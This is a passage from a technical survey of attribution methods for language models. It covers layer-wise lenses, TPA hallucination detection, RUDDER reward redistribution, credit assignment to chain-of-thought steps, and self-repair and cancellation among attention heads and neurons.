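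*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) calculates the map instead of training it. Its Jacobian lens, or J-lens, multiplies $h_l$ by a matrix $J_l$ before the readout. The matrix describes how a small change at layer $l$ affects the final vectors, averaged over a thousand prompts and over the current and later positions. In effect, the lens replaces the remaining layers with their average linear effect.

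Like the logit lens, the J-lens gives the model's actual prediction after the last layer, so the differences between its readings at successive layers also telescope. If a word appears in the J-lens readings at layer 7 but in the logit lens readings only at layer 22, the two splits will attribute the same probability to different layers.

### TPA separates attention, MLPs and normalisation

*TPA* uses a finer version of the same idea to detect when a model's answer contradicts the documents it was given. It takes a reading after every attention block and every MLP layer, and it leaves the final normalisation out of these readings:

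$$\Phi(h) = \frac{\exp(h\cdot d_y)}{\sum_w \exp(h\cdot d_w)}$$

If $h_l$ is the vector after layer $l$, $\tilde h_l$ is the vector between that layer's attention block and its MLP, and $p$ is the final probability, the shares are:

| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Token embedding | $\Phi(h_0)$ |
| Attention in layer $l$ | $\Phi(\tilde h_l)-\Phi(h_{l-1})$ |
| MLP in layer $l$ | $\Phi(h_l)-\Phi(\tilde h_l)$ |
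| Final normalisation | $p-\Phi(h_L)$ |

Here $h_0$ is the embedding and $L$ is the last layer. The embedding's share is the whole first reading, so the shares sum to $p$ with no baseline to subtract.

IG-Lens assigns no share to the final normalisation because every reading already includes it, whereas TPA can assign it a large share. For example, if the unnormalised vector gives a logit lead of 0.5 over a single rival and normalisation raises this to 5, the probability rises from 0.622 to 0.993. TPA assigns the difference of 0.371 to the normalisation, while IG-Lens would distribute it among the layers. The two methods can therefore split the same prediction differently even if they use the same layers.

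The heads within an attention block have no order, so TPA needs a rule to divide the block's share among them. It computes how much each head adds to the target token's logit and applies a softmax to these numbers. Suppose the block raises the probability by 0.3 and its three heads add 2, 0 and −1 to the logit. The heads get 0.253, 0.034 and 0.013. As with the softmax rule in *DePass*, the last head gets positive credit despite lowering the target's logit. If the block instead lowers the probability by 0.3, because its heads raised a rival token's logit even more, the first head gets −0.253, the largest share of the decrease, even though it raised the target's logit the most.

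*TPA* justifies the rule with a first-order approximation. A head's effect on the probability is roughly $p_y(1-p_y)$ times its logit contribution, minus a term for its effect on other tokens, where $p_y$ is the probability read out before the attention block. But this approximation supports splitting in proportion to the logit contributions. The rule uses a softmax instead because a proportional split becomes unstable when the contributions nearly cancel.

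Finally, TPA divides each head's share among the user's question, the retrieved documents, the answer so far and the current token, using the head's attention weights. These four sources, plus the embedding, the MLPs and the final normalisation, make seven sources for every token's probability. Splitting a head's share this way has the problem described in the previous section, that a head can attend strongly to a position and take little from it.

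#### Detecting hallucinations

To turn the shares into a detector, *TPA* averages each source separately over nouns, numerals, verbs and other parts of speech. The reasoning is that heavy reliance on the MLPs, thought to store much of the model's own knowledge, is normal for "the" but suspicious for a name. With seven sources and 18 parts of speech, each answer becomes a list of 126 numbers. Decision-tree classifiers then learn from labelled examples which patterns go with hallucinations.

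The table shows F1 scores, which combine how many hallucinations a detector catches with how many of its alarms are correct (higher is better):

| Answers tested | TPA | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | 0.724 | 0.719 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B | 0.798 | 0.773 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-3-8B | 0.784 | 0.780 |
| RAGTruth, Mistral-7B | 0.870 | 0.800 |
| RAGTruth, Qwen3-8B | 0.601 | 0.549 |
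| Dolly, Llama-2-7B | 0.753 | 0.783 |
| Dolly, Llama-2-13B | 0.808 | 0.760 |
| Dolly, Llama-3-8B | 0.753 | 0.710 |

TPA comes first in seven of the eight comparisons, though two of those leads are tiny. It has larger leads on Mistral and Qwen3, but over only two rivals. The Dolly set has just 100 examples. The labels for Qwen3 came from an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, which matched human labels 82% of the time on other answers. The paper also reports AUC, but some of the rivals' values on Dolly are negative, which is impossible for an AUC.

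The classifier can detect hallucinations well even if the shares are incorrect, because it can use any number that correlates with hallucination. Much of its performance comes from grouping the shares by part of speech. Averaging the seven shares over all words instead lowered F1 from 0.798 to 0.751 for Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth, and from 0.808 to 0.583 on Dolly. The shares also sum to the token's probability, and low probability is a known sign of hallucination. A classifier given only the probabilities, grouped in the same way, would show how much the split adds.

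The classifiers' use of the normalisation share is another reason for caution. A high share for numerals pointed to hallucination in Llama-2-7B but to a faithful answer in Llama-2-13B. *TPA* suggests that larger models may use normalisation differently. The share, which is the difference between the last unnormalised reading and the true output, may also have no stable meaning across models.

### No credit for what later layers do

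Like direct logit attribution, both methods ignore what later layers do with a layer's output. Nguyen accepts this as "the price of exactness".

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) shows how much a split across layers can leave out. Gemma-3-4B, a model with 34 layers, completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". At the last word of the prompt, "Austin" entered the J-lens's top five only at layer 26. A split of the J-lens readings at that word would therefore give most of the credit to layer 26 and later layers.

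But the answer depended on computation in earlier layers at another position. The J-lens could decode "Texas" at the word "Dallas" starting at layer 6. When Zahedi and colleagues replaced "Texas" with "California" in that position's vector at layer 21, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The same kind of swap produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs of US cities. Copying the whole vector from a prompt about another city changed the answer up to layer 24 but had no effect from layer 25 on, by which point the last position already held the information.

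A word can also be readable without the model using it. At layer 25, "Texas" was the J-lens's top word at the last position. Swapping the state there gave the new state's capital in at most 8% of the pairs, and on the Dallas prompt the model answered "California". Splitting the probability of "Texas" at that position would credit some layers with raising it, although the model doesn't seem to compute the capital from that copy.

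Nguyen proposes testing IG-Lens by removing the layer where a token has its onset, which should lower the token's probability more than removing other layers. Nguyen's public code contained no results from such a test in August 2026, and no published study appears to have run it. Removing an early layer disturbs everything after it, so it may lower the probability a lot regardless of the onset. A fairer test would remove the same layer for many tokens and check whether probability falls most for the tokens with their onset there.

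## Crediting tokens and reasoning steps with changes in the prediction

Splitting a probability across layers requires the model's internal vectors, but splitting it across the text requires only the model's outputs. We give the model the first piece of a text, then the first two pieces, and so on, and record the probability $p_i$ of some fixed answer each time. Piece $i$ gets the change as its credit, and the credits telescope:

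$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-p_{i-1}) = p_n-p_0$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability before the model has read any of the pieces. A piece can be a token, a sentence or a paragraph, and the same sum works for logits or log probabilities. Applying it to the logit of a left-to-right recurrent classifier gives the hidden-state differences described earlier. One advantage over layer-wise differences is that each $p_i$ can be the model's actual prediction for a shorter text.

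### Assigning reward to actions

An early statement of the method comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. In many games the reward comes only at the end, so it is hard to tell which actions led to it. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains an LSTM to predict, at each step, the game's total reward. The change in that prediction after each action is then used as the action's immediate reward.

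Suppose the prediction starts at 0, moves through 10 and 60, and ends at 55, but the game's total reward is 70. The three actions get credits of 10, 50 and −5. The remaining 15 is the LSTM's error, which RUDDER adds as a separate reward at the end so that the total is still 70.

Even if the individual credits are poor, their exact sum keeps each game's total reward the same, so the best strategy for the original game is also the best one under the new rewards. A bad split can still slow learning. In the ideal split, an action's expected credit is the difference between consecutive Q-values, where a Q-value is the expected total reward after taking a given action in a given state.

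Arjona-Medina and colleagues also identified a problem they call "explaining away". If the last screen of a game shows everything that happened, a network can predict the total reward from that screen alone, and the actions that caused it get no credit. They address this by feeding the network the changes between consecutive states. Across 52 Atari games, RUDDER learned faster than PPO, a standard method, in 32 and ended with higher scores in 29, so the overall benefit was modest. The benefit was larger in games with long delays, such as Bowling, where RUDDER moved reward from the end of the game to the actions that steer the ball.

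### Credit is different from surprise

Another exact decomposition also gives one number per token. By the chain rule of probability, the log probability of a whole generated text is

$$\log P(s_1,\dots,s_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}).$$

Each term in the chain rule measures how surprising a token was given the text before it, not how much the token mattered to the answer. Suppose a model starts a sentence with "Thus", which it does only 10% of the time. The chain rule gives this token a term of ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30. But if the model reaches the right answer 60% of the time with or without the word, the prediction doesn't change and the token's credit is 0.

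The two quantities are related if $p_i$ is the probability that the model's own continuation reaches answer $y$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{p_i}{p_{i-1}}=\frac{P(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1},y)}{P(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})}\le\frac{1}{P(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})}.$$

A token can't raise the log probability of the answer by more than its surprise (its negative log probability), so a predictable token never gets much credit. A surprising token may get a lot or none.

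### Following an answer through a chain of thought

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. Researchers commonly get a prediction partway through the chain in one of two ways. They can cut the chain off, append something like "Therefore, the final answer is", and read the probabilities of the possible answers. Or they can let the model finish the chain many times from that point and count how often it reaches a given answer. The first method takes much less compute. *STEP* (2026) uses it for tasks with a fixed list of answers and needs one forward pass per reasoning step.

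*Think or Not?* (2025) makes the model answer after each paragraph of its reasoning and computes the entropy of the answer distribution, which is high when the probability is spread across several answers. A step's information gain is the drop in entropy, so the gains add up to the total drop. But entropy doesn't depend on which answer is more likely, so moving from 50–50 to 90–10 between two answers is a gain of 0.37 nats whether the answer at 90% is right or wrong. The paper therefore adds a version that tracks the log probability of the correct answer, although its printed formula has the wrong sign and is positive when the correct answer becomes less likely.

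In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, entropy fell over the course of chains that led to correct answers. Those chains also had lower entropy before any reasoning. On the true-or-false logic puzzles of ProntoQA, entropy rose before it fell, so the early steps had negative gains. Stopping once the entropy was low enough cut the number of tokens by 50.8% across six benchmarks and raised average accuracy by 1.1%. Entropy is therefore a decent signal for when to stop, but this result doesn't test how the gains are split among steps, because a stopping rule needs only their running total.

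#### The potential of an unfinished chain

In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define the potential of a partial chain of thought as the probability that the model reaches the correct answer from there. They estimate it from 128 sampled continuations. A step's credit is the change in potential from before the step to after it.

Before the model writes a step, the potential equals the average of its values after each possible next step, weighted by the steps' probabilities. The credit therefore averages to zero over those steps, and a step gets positive credit only if it raises the potential above that average. A step that the model always writes gets exactly zero, even if the answer depends on it. Bachmann and colleagues give the example of a long multiplication that the model performs reliably but can't skip.

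They also prove that among chains that end correctly, the potential rises or stays level on average from each token to the next. Individual chains are much more erratic. The table covers correct chains on AIME-2024, a set of 30 competition problems, leaving out problems that a model always solves:

| Share of correct chains | Sharp drop | Sharp rise | Never falls much | Very late rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
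| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5% | 40% | 45% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.5% | 62% | 42% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 46% | 15% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40% | 37% | 17% | 5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | 41% | 55% | 15% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 18% | 36% | 36% | 0% |

Many of the drops come from approaches that look promising but fail. Bachmann and colleagues say that reasoning models produce such detours more often, but the table doesn't really support this, since both Llama models had more sharp drops than Qwen3-32B. The very late rises are mostly lucky guesses. In one chain, Qwen3-0.6B's long reasoning didn't raise the potential at all. The model then output the correct answer, 80, along with a statement that its reasoning didn't support it.

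The credits also don't match what people find difficult. In one problem, Aya walks to a coffee shop at different speeds. A small Qwen2.5 model set up two equations and solved them for her speed, but these steps raised the potential only slightly. Most of the credit went to substituting the speed into an equation to find the time she spent in the shop. The model apparently fails more often at this easier step, which is useful to know, but that doesn't mean setting up the equations was unimportant.

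Sampling noise also affects the credits. When the potential is near 0.5, an estimate from 128 samples has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 6 points. Small credits may therefore be pure noise. The credits still add up exactly, because errors in the intermediate estimates cancel.

#### The step at which the answer becomes fixed

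In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) make the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning and look for the sentence that increases its confidence most. For gpt-oss-20b on the MATH-500 problems, this increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The sentence came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning for gemma-4-26B, depending on the dataset, and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. Confidence stayed high after that sentence, and the researchers describe the remaining steps as "epiphenomenal", meaning that those steps have no effect on the answer.

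Two choices affect these numbers. First, the analysis included only chains in which the model was wrong without reasoning and its confidence rose by at least 0.5. Second, the formula tracks confidence in whichever answer the model currently ranks highest. If the model goes from 70% confidence in a wrong answer to 90% in the right one, the step gets a credit of only 0.2, although confidence in the right answer rose by at least 0.6.

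As a further test, they changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains for problems from AIME 2025. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and cut off the rest of the chain, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they instead changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary and kept the earlier text intact, it stayed the same in 95%. At 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%. The text before the boundary clearly matters more, but the later text also has some effect, since changing half of its numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs.

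### Credit for stating a result

When a model is forced to answer after each sentence of its reasoning, the answer often improves most at the sentence that states the result, because the model can then copy it. The earlier steps that made the result derivable may get almost no credit. Sampling continuations instead moves credit to the point where the model becomes likely to find the result.

Consider the question of how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. A tempting answer is 20, four for each digit, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary, so the correct answer is 19. Suppose a chain decides to convert the number to decimal, computes 419,430, and then states "19 bits". With made-up but plausible probabilities for the correct answer, the two ways of reading the prediction might give:

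| | At the start | Plan to convert | Decimal value | "19 bits" | Sum of credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer: probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.95 | |
| Forced answer: credit | | 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Sampled continuations: probability | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 | |
| Sampled continuations: credit | | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.55 |

Both splits are exact, but one credits the answer sentence and the other credits the plan. The question comes from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), which studied 20 chains from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. In the real chain, the model was heading towards an answer of 20 until sentence 13 started the conversion. Resampling from each sentence showed a large jump in accuracy at sentence 13. Forced answers did not show this jump.

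Across the chains Bogdan and colleagues studied, calculations scored highest with forced answers, while plans and moments of doubt or backtracking scored highest with resampling. Their scores are not an exact decomposition, because they compare whole answer distributions using KL divergence, which is never negative and doesn't telescope. The contrast between the two ways of reading a prediction still applies to prefix differences.

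*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows how strongly a model can depend on a stated answer. Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B worked solutions to 300 school maths problems, with errors introduced into the last third of each. Accuracy fell by 76 percentage points when the solutions ended with a line giving the answer, but by only 4 points when he removed that line. Several models with about 7 billion parameters almost always failed when correct reasoning ended with a wrong answer line. A 32-billion-parameter model followed the wrong line only 1% of the time, so large models may be much less prone to this. In smaller models, a jump in a forced answer may often mark the place where the answer first appears in the text.

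Credits also depend on the order of the steps when one step's effect depends on another. Suppose that either of two steps alone raises the answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.95. The first to appear gets a credit of 0.75 and the second gets 0, though deleting either one leaves the probability unchanged. If the answer instead needs both steps, the second gets the 0.75, though deleting either one lowers the probability by 0.75. A text has a natural order, so nobody has to pick one arbitrarily, but a step isn't redundant or decisive just because it comes second. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully deal with steps that are each sufficient on their own.

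### What a forced answer measures

Forcing an answer puts the model in a situation it wouldn't have reached by itself. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, measured the effect by comparing forced answers with eight free continuations from the same point, using Qwen3-32B in thinking mode on MATH-500. One tenth of the way through the reasoning chain, at least six of the eight continuations were correct for 70% of the problems, but only 34% of the forced answers were correct.

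Some of the failures seem to come from interrupting an unfinished calculation. When forced to answer early, the model gave 50 for $1-2+3-4+\dots+99-100$, which equals −50. Given $f(x)=2^x$ and asked for the square root of $f(f(f(f(1))))$, it gave the intermediate value 4 instead of 256. In both cases, all eight free continuations were correct. The gap between forced and free answers shrank to less than 5 points by 70% of the way through, as the request for an answer became a more natural continuation. Part of the credit that later steps get from forced answers therefore comes from the interruption being less disruptive.

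Wang and Zhu conclude that models know the answer before they can say it, but the result doesn't require that explanation. A model can still do the missing reasoning in its free continuation, and this one solves 82% of the problems anyway. Wang and Zhu didn't test continuations from the start of the chain, so it is unclear how much the first tenth contributed.

The wording of the request also affects the answer. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, stopped two smaller reasoning models at the same points and asked for the answer in two different ways. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a chain and 16% of the time near the end. An early step could therefore gain or lose credit because of how the researcher phrased the request.

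A model can also give a stable answer and later change it. On one problem, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave the same wrong answer, 37, to ten forced requests in a row, and later reached the correct 46. In 736 of 1,500 chains from this model, the forced answers agreed for a while on an answer that the model later abandoned, and 84% of those chains ended correctly. This makes the boundary hard to recognise from stable answers while the model is still reasoning, but it doesn't refute Scalena and colleagues, who locate the boundary using the whole chain.

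If the request leaves room for more text, the recorded answer can reflect reasoning that wasn't in the prefix. *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that some models, when cut off very early, continue reasoning in the answer section.

### Removing a step or suppressing it

Other methods change a step and measure the effect. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, which deletes each sentence or other unit in turn, leaves the rest of the text unchanged, and measures the average log probability per token of every later unit. It then fits a linear model with an intercept and one coefficient for each earlier unit. Each deletion provides data for all the later units, so the number of forward passes grows only linearly with the length of the chain.

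With one deletion per unit and no penalty on the coefficients, the linear model fits the data perfectly, and each coefficient is the drop in log probability from deleting that unit. The coefficients and the intercept add up to the original log probability because the intercept is whatever remains after subtracting the coefficients. Wei and colleagues interpret the intercept as the log probability with nothing before the unit, but the two can differ. In the example of two steps that each suffice, both coefficients are 0 and the intercept is $\ln 0.95\approx-0.05$, whereas the log probability without either step is $\ln 0.2\approx-1.61$. AttriCoT's scores are therefore not guaranteed to sum to the change from an empty prefix to the full one.

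In return, AttriCoT's scores predict the effects of deletions fairly well. Wei and colleagues removed the highest-ranked units, up to 20% of them, and measured how far the log probability of later text fell. In 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, AttriCoT beat a method from *Thought Anchors* that blocks attention to one sentence at a time. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored 231 against 196 for one model and 167 against 161 for another. However, the test favours AttriCoT because it deletes units the same way AttriCoT does when computing its scores.

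Deleting a sentence can also understate its importance, because the model can still read its result if a later sentence repeats it. Letting the model rewrite the rest of the chain doesn't solve this. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that the content of a removed sentence often reappears further on, and therefore also measures the sentence's importance when its content is absent from the entire chain.

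Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, avoid editing the text. For each step, they briefly train a copy of the model to make that step unlikely after the text before it, while keeping its other predictions close to the original. They then take the answer that the original model gives when forced just before the step, and compare the average log probability that the two models assign to it:

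$$c_n=\big|\,\ell_{\text{original}}(a_n\mid h_n)-\ell_{\text{altered}}(a_n\mid h_n)\,\big|$$

Here $h_n$ is the question and all the steps before step $n$, and $a_n$ is the forced answer. The idea is that the training suppresses the computation behind the step, so a large change means the model's answer relied on it. This can credit a preparatory step that hasn't yet improved the prediction, which prefix differences would miss.

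These credits need not add up to a meaningful total, because each comes from a different altered model and may concern a different answer. Taking the absolute value also removes the sign, so a helpful step and a harmful one can get the same score.

Li and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the lowest-scoring steps from 50 correct chains. Accuracy stayed higher than with rankings based on attention or entropy, especially when they deleted a large share of the steps. The altered models did about equally well on unrelated problems whether the suppressed step had a high or a low score, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the difference. They also used predicted scores in reinforcement learning to discourage low-scoring steps and protect high-scoring ones. This shortened responses by up to 62% on average and raised accuracy by up to 8.4 percentage points.

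Interventional step credit still depends on forced answers. Early in a chain, $a_n$ may be a placeholder like the 37 above, and the score then measures how much a step affects an answer that the model would have discarded.

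## When later components erase or restore a contribution

Suppose head A, in an early layer, adds 3 to a token's logit. Head B, in a later layer, reads head A's output and adds −3, and everything else in the model adds 1. Direct logit attribution gives these parts shares of 3, −3 and 1, which sum exactly to the logit of 1. But if we remove head A and rerun the model, head B has nothing to cancel and adds 0. The logit is still 1, so head A's total effect is zero despite its share of 3.

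Head B's share of −3 is accurate. Removing the head raises the logit by 3, from 1 to 4, because no later component reads its output. Head A's share is inaccurate because another component responds to that head's output.

### Heads that erase earlier output

Cancelling earlier output may help a model because all its heads and MLP layers share one residual stream with limited room. Elhage and colleagues speculated in 2021 that some components erase information that earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional residual stream, in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023).

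They needed to measure how much of a component's output $b$ is still present in a vector $a$, and used the projection ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

The ratio is about 1 if the residual stream still contains all of $b$ and 0 if $b$ has been completely erased. A component that writes $-0.5\,b$ has a ratio of −0.5.

On 300 samples of training text, the output of one first-layer head stayed in the stream almost unchanged through the second layer. After the third layer's attention block, the median ratio fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that block wrote in the opposite direction to the first-layer head, and together they removed about 91% of its output.

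Two components can write in opposite directions without either responding to the other. To test whether the six heads were responding to the first-layer head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted that head's output from the values that the six heads read, and changed nothing else. The ratio after the block was then 0.91, so most of the erasure was a response to the first-layer head.

The effect on attribution was measured using the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens. The first-layer head's share of this difference correlated at −0.70 with the share from the erasing heads' response to that head. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first-layer head's apparent contribution.

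Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts designed to make attribution misleading. They picked tokens whose readout directions happened to line up with the head's output, such as "bottom" and "Church", and built prompts for which the model predicted them. For "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model preferred "bottom" to "top" by 1.07 logits, and attribution assigned a substantial part of this preference to the first-layer head. But when they replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, its share hardly changed, whereas the shares of other highly ranked heads changed a lot. The head pushes towards "bottom" whatever the text is about, so its share doesn't show that it used the cupboard prompt to work out the answer.

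They conclude that the head doesn't directly contribute to these predictions. That goes a bit too far, because the head does write in the direction of "bottom", which is all a direct contribution means. The test also tracked the head's share, not the model's output, so it doesn't show how much the preference for "bottom" would change without the head. The erasure results suggest it would change little, but they concern one head in one small model. Janiak and colleagues recommend adding activation patching and averaging over prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant push towards one token cancels out.

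### Early work on self-repair

In self-repair, later components make up for part of a removed contribution. The studies that established it date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are now old, though researchers still debate the explanations those studies gave.

The first case came from the indirect object task. When researchers disabled the heads that copy the right name to GPT-2 Small's output, other heads began copying it. The researchers called these other heads backup name movers. McGrath and colleagues then removed whole layers from a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it completed factual statements, and found that later layers partly compensated. They called this the Hydra effect. They also found late MLP layers that lower the logit of the token the model is about to predict. When earlier layers raise that logit less, these MLP layers lower it less.

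Copy suppression is a similar mechanism in an attention head. In 2023, McDougall and colleagues described a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers a token's logit when earlier layers are predicting that token and it already appears in the text. If we remove a component that was predicting the token, the head suppresses the token less. This explains part of the backup behaviour in the indirect object task.

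Rushing and Nanda call this kind of self-repair anti-erasure. The logit changes little because removing the component also ends the erasure of its contribution. As in the opening example, no other component takes over its function.

Researchers tested single heads in several model families on ordinary text, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. For many heads in later layers, this changed the correct token's logit by less than the head's contribution, so self-repair isn't limited to special tasks. Self-repair was also very erratic. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the head's contribution, so the correct token's logit rose when they replaced the output of a head that had been helping it. For some heads, contribution and effect had no clear correlation.

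Part of the compensation comes from the final normalisation. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, measured from the average of all logits, and a head contributes 0.5 of it. Removing the head leaves 14.5. If the residual stream vector also gets slightly shorter, so that normalisation scales everything up by 2%, the logit ends at 14.79. It falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though the other components' outputs are unchanged.

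Rushing and Nanda estimate that when a head is removed, normalisation makes up for around 30% of its direct effect on average, across the tokens where the head contributes most. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity, and they warn against treating the number as precise. The number also depends on how the researcher removes the head. For one head in Pythia-160M, setting the output to zero reduced the normalisation scale on all of these tokens, while replacing it with the head's output on other text reduced the scale on 91% of them.

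Like the 49% attribution error in GPT-2 Small, the 30% refers to a single logit, and it could be far smaller for a logit difference. Suppose a rival token has a logit of 14 and the head contributes nothing to it. After the removal, normalisation raises the rival's logit to 14.28. The correct token's lead falls from 1 to 0.51, a loss of 0.49, which is almost all of the head's contribution. Normalisation therefore restores almost none of the lead, even though it restores more than half of the loss in the correct token's logit.

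Much of the remaining compensation comes from a few neurons in the last MLP layer. In over 40% of the cases tested in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the layer's 11,008 restored at least a tenth of one head's contribution. The neurons that compensate vary from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of the tokens.

Erasure doesn't obviously explain the backup name movers, which seem to start copying names when the main name movers are removed. Rushing and Nanda took the vector that the main name movers read and copied it into the input of the backup heads, which then copied names too. They suggest that after copying the name, the main heads remove the signal that the task is unfinished. Without the main heads, the signal stays in the stream and the backup heads respond to it.

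### Compensation that was there before the removal

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the word "repair" is misleading, because the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the removed one. In the opening example, head B was writing −3 before any ablation.

Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers varied the values of these neurons, rather than deleting them, on a scale they call the dose, $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$ a neuron keeps its normal value, at $\lambda=-1$ it takes the value it has on the partner statement, and at $\lambda=0$ its value is halfway between the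 two.

At each dose they measured how much other parts of the model, mostly single neurons, contributed to the verdict. A part that switches on to repair damage should contribute the same amount until the signal gets weak enough, and then rise. Most parts instead followed a straight line,

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda,$$

where "own" is what the part contributes independently of the main neurons and the slope $\gamma$ is how strongly it responds to them. Of the 81 parts that come after the main neurons, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. For 52 of these the slope was negative, meaning that they oppose the main neurons' signal. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½, with a typical error of 9% of each part's range.

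On the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten testable heads followed a linear relationship, and all seven opposed the signal.

The dose scale also shows that removing a component can have very different effects. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the neutral midpoint is 3. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement is a dose of −3, which signals "false" more strongly than the neuron's value of 2 on the false statement. On the false statement, zero is a dose of 3, so setting the neuron to zero strengthens its "false" signal.

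Other kinds of removal have similar problems. Replacing a neuron with its average over a balanced dataset is neutral overall, but it gave doses as large as 5.1 on some pairs. Replacing it with its value on a random statement from the task gives a dose near 1 or near −1, depending on whether that statement is true or false. Some of the erratic behaviour that Rushing and Nanda reported may therefore come from removals of different strengths, although Ahmad and colleagues studied a different task and different components.

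They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This is hard to compare with the earlier 30% because swapping in a neuron's value from a similar statement doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream vector, and because they measured a difference between logits, which rescaling affects less.

The evidence covers only two tasks, each with two clear-cut answers. Ahmad and colleagues chose parts of the four models to study by looking for ones that write words related to truth or falsehood, so other parts may oppose the signal less often. The straight line also holds only for doses between −1 and 1. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that does nothing in a normal run and switches on after a removal.

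An attribution can reveal one kind of compensation but not the other. The table compares the opening example with a case in which head B is a true backup, which adds 3 only if head A is missing:

| | Head B erases | Head B is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of head A, head B and the rest | 3, −3, 1 | 3, 0, 1 |
| Logit | 1 | 4 |
| Logit without head A | 1 | 4 |
| Logit without head B | 4 | 4 |
| Logit without either | 1 | 1 |

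Removing head A leaves the logit unchanged in both cases. If head B erases, its share of −3 suggests cancellation but doesn't show what is being cancelled. If head B is a backup, its share is zero and the attribution gives no sign of its role. We can distinguish the cases by removing both heads, because the logit stays at 1 if head B erases and falls from 4 to 1 if it is a backup.

### Opposing contributions in eighteen models

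Large cancellations are common. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) splits logits into contributions from single MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads. Across eighteen models, the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution. If the net is 10 logits, the components contribute +80 and −70. Ahmad and colleagues, following Oskin's abstract, describe the opposing contributions as seven times the supporting ones. Taken literally, that would mean +10 and −70, a net of −60, and the model would be unlikely to predict the token.

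This doesn't mean that seven eighths of the positive contributions are later erased, because many of the tens of thousands of small contributions will have opposite signs even if no component responds to another. Oskin also looked for circuits that suppress a particular rival token, using pairs of similar contexts in which different tokens win. The contributions against the losing token were no different from those against any other token, and it lost because the winner was pushed up more.

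Cancellation makes it hard to count how many components matter. Oskin's main model, which is the size of GPT-2 Small, has 46,080 of these small components. On a typical prediction, the 53 with the largest positive shares add up to 90% of the net contribution, while reaching 90% of the total absolute contribution takes 23,971 components. The shorter list is much easier to work with but can mislead. In the opening example, head A's share of 3 already exceeds the net of 1, so the list would stop at head A, which makes no difference to the output.

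Oskin therefore also removed components and reran the model. Removing the 13 highest-ranked components was typically enough to change the predicted token, whereas removing random components changed it in at most 5% of cases. The ranking thus identifies components that matter, but the sizes of the shares are much less reliable. Removing the top 4, 16 or 64 components lowered the token's logit by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their shares.

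Oskin attributes the missing half to self-repair. Normalisation may also account for some of it, because this test tracked a single logit. Oskin recommends elsewhere measuring the token's lead over its strongest rival, for much the same reason as in the example with logits of 15 and 14. The choice of measure made little difference in Oskin's own model, but in the original GPT-2, removing components with positive shares tended to raise the token's raw logit.

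### Comparisons that disagree

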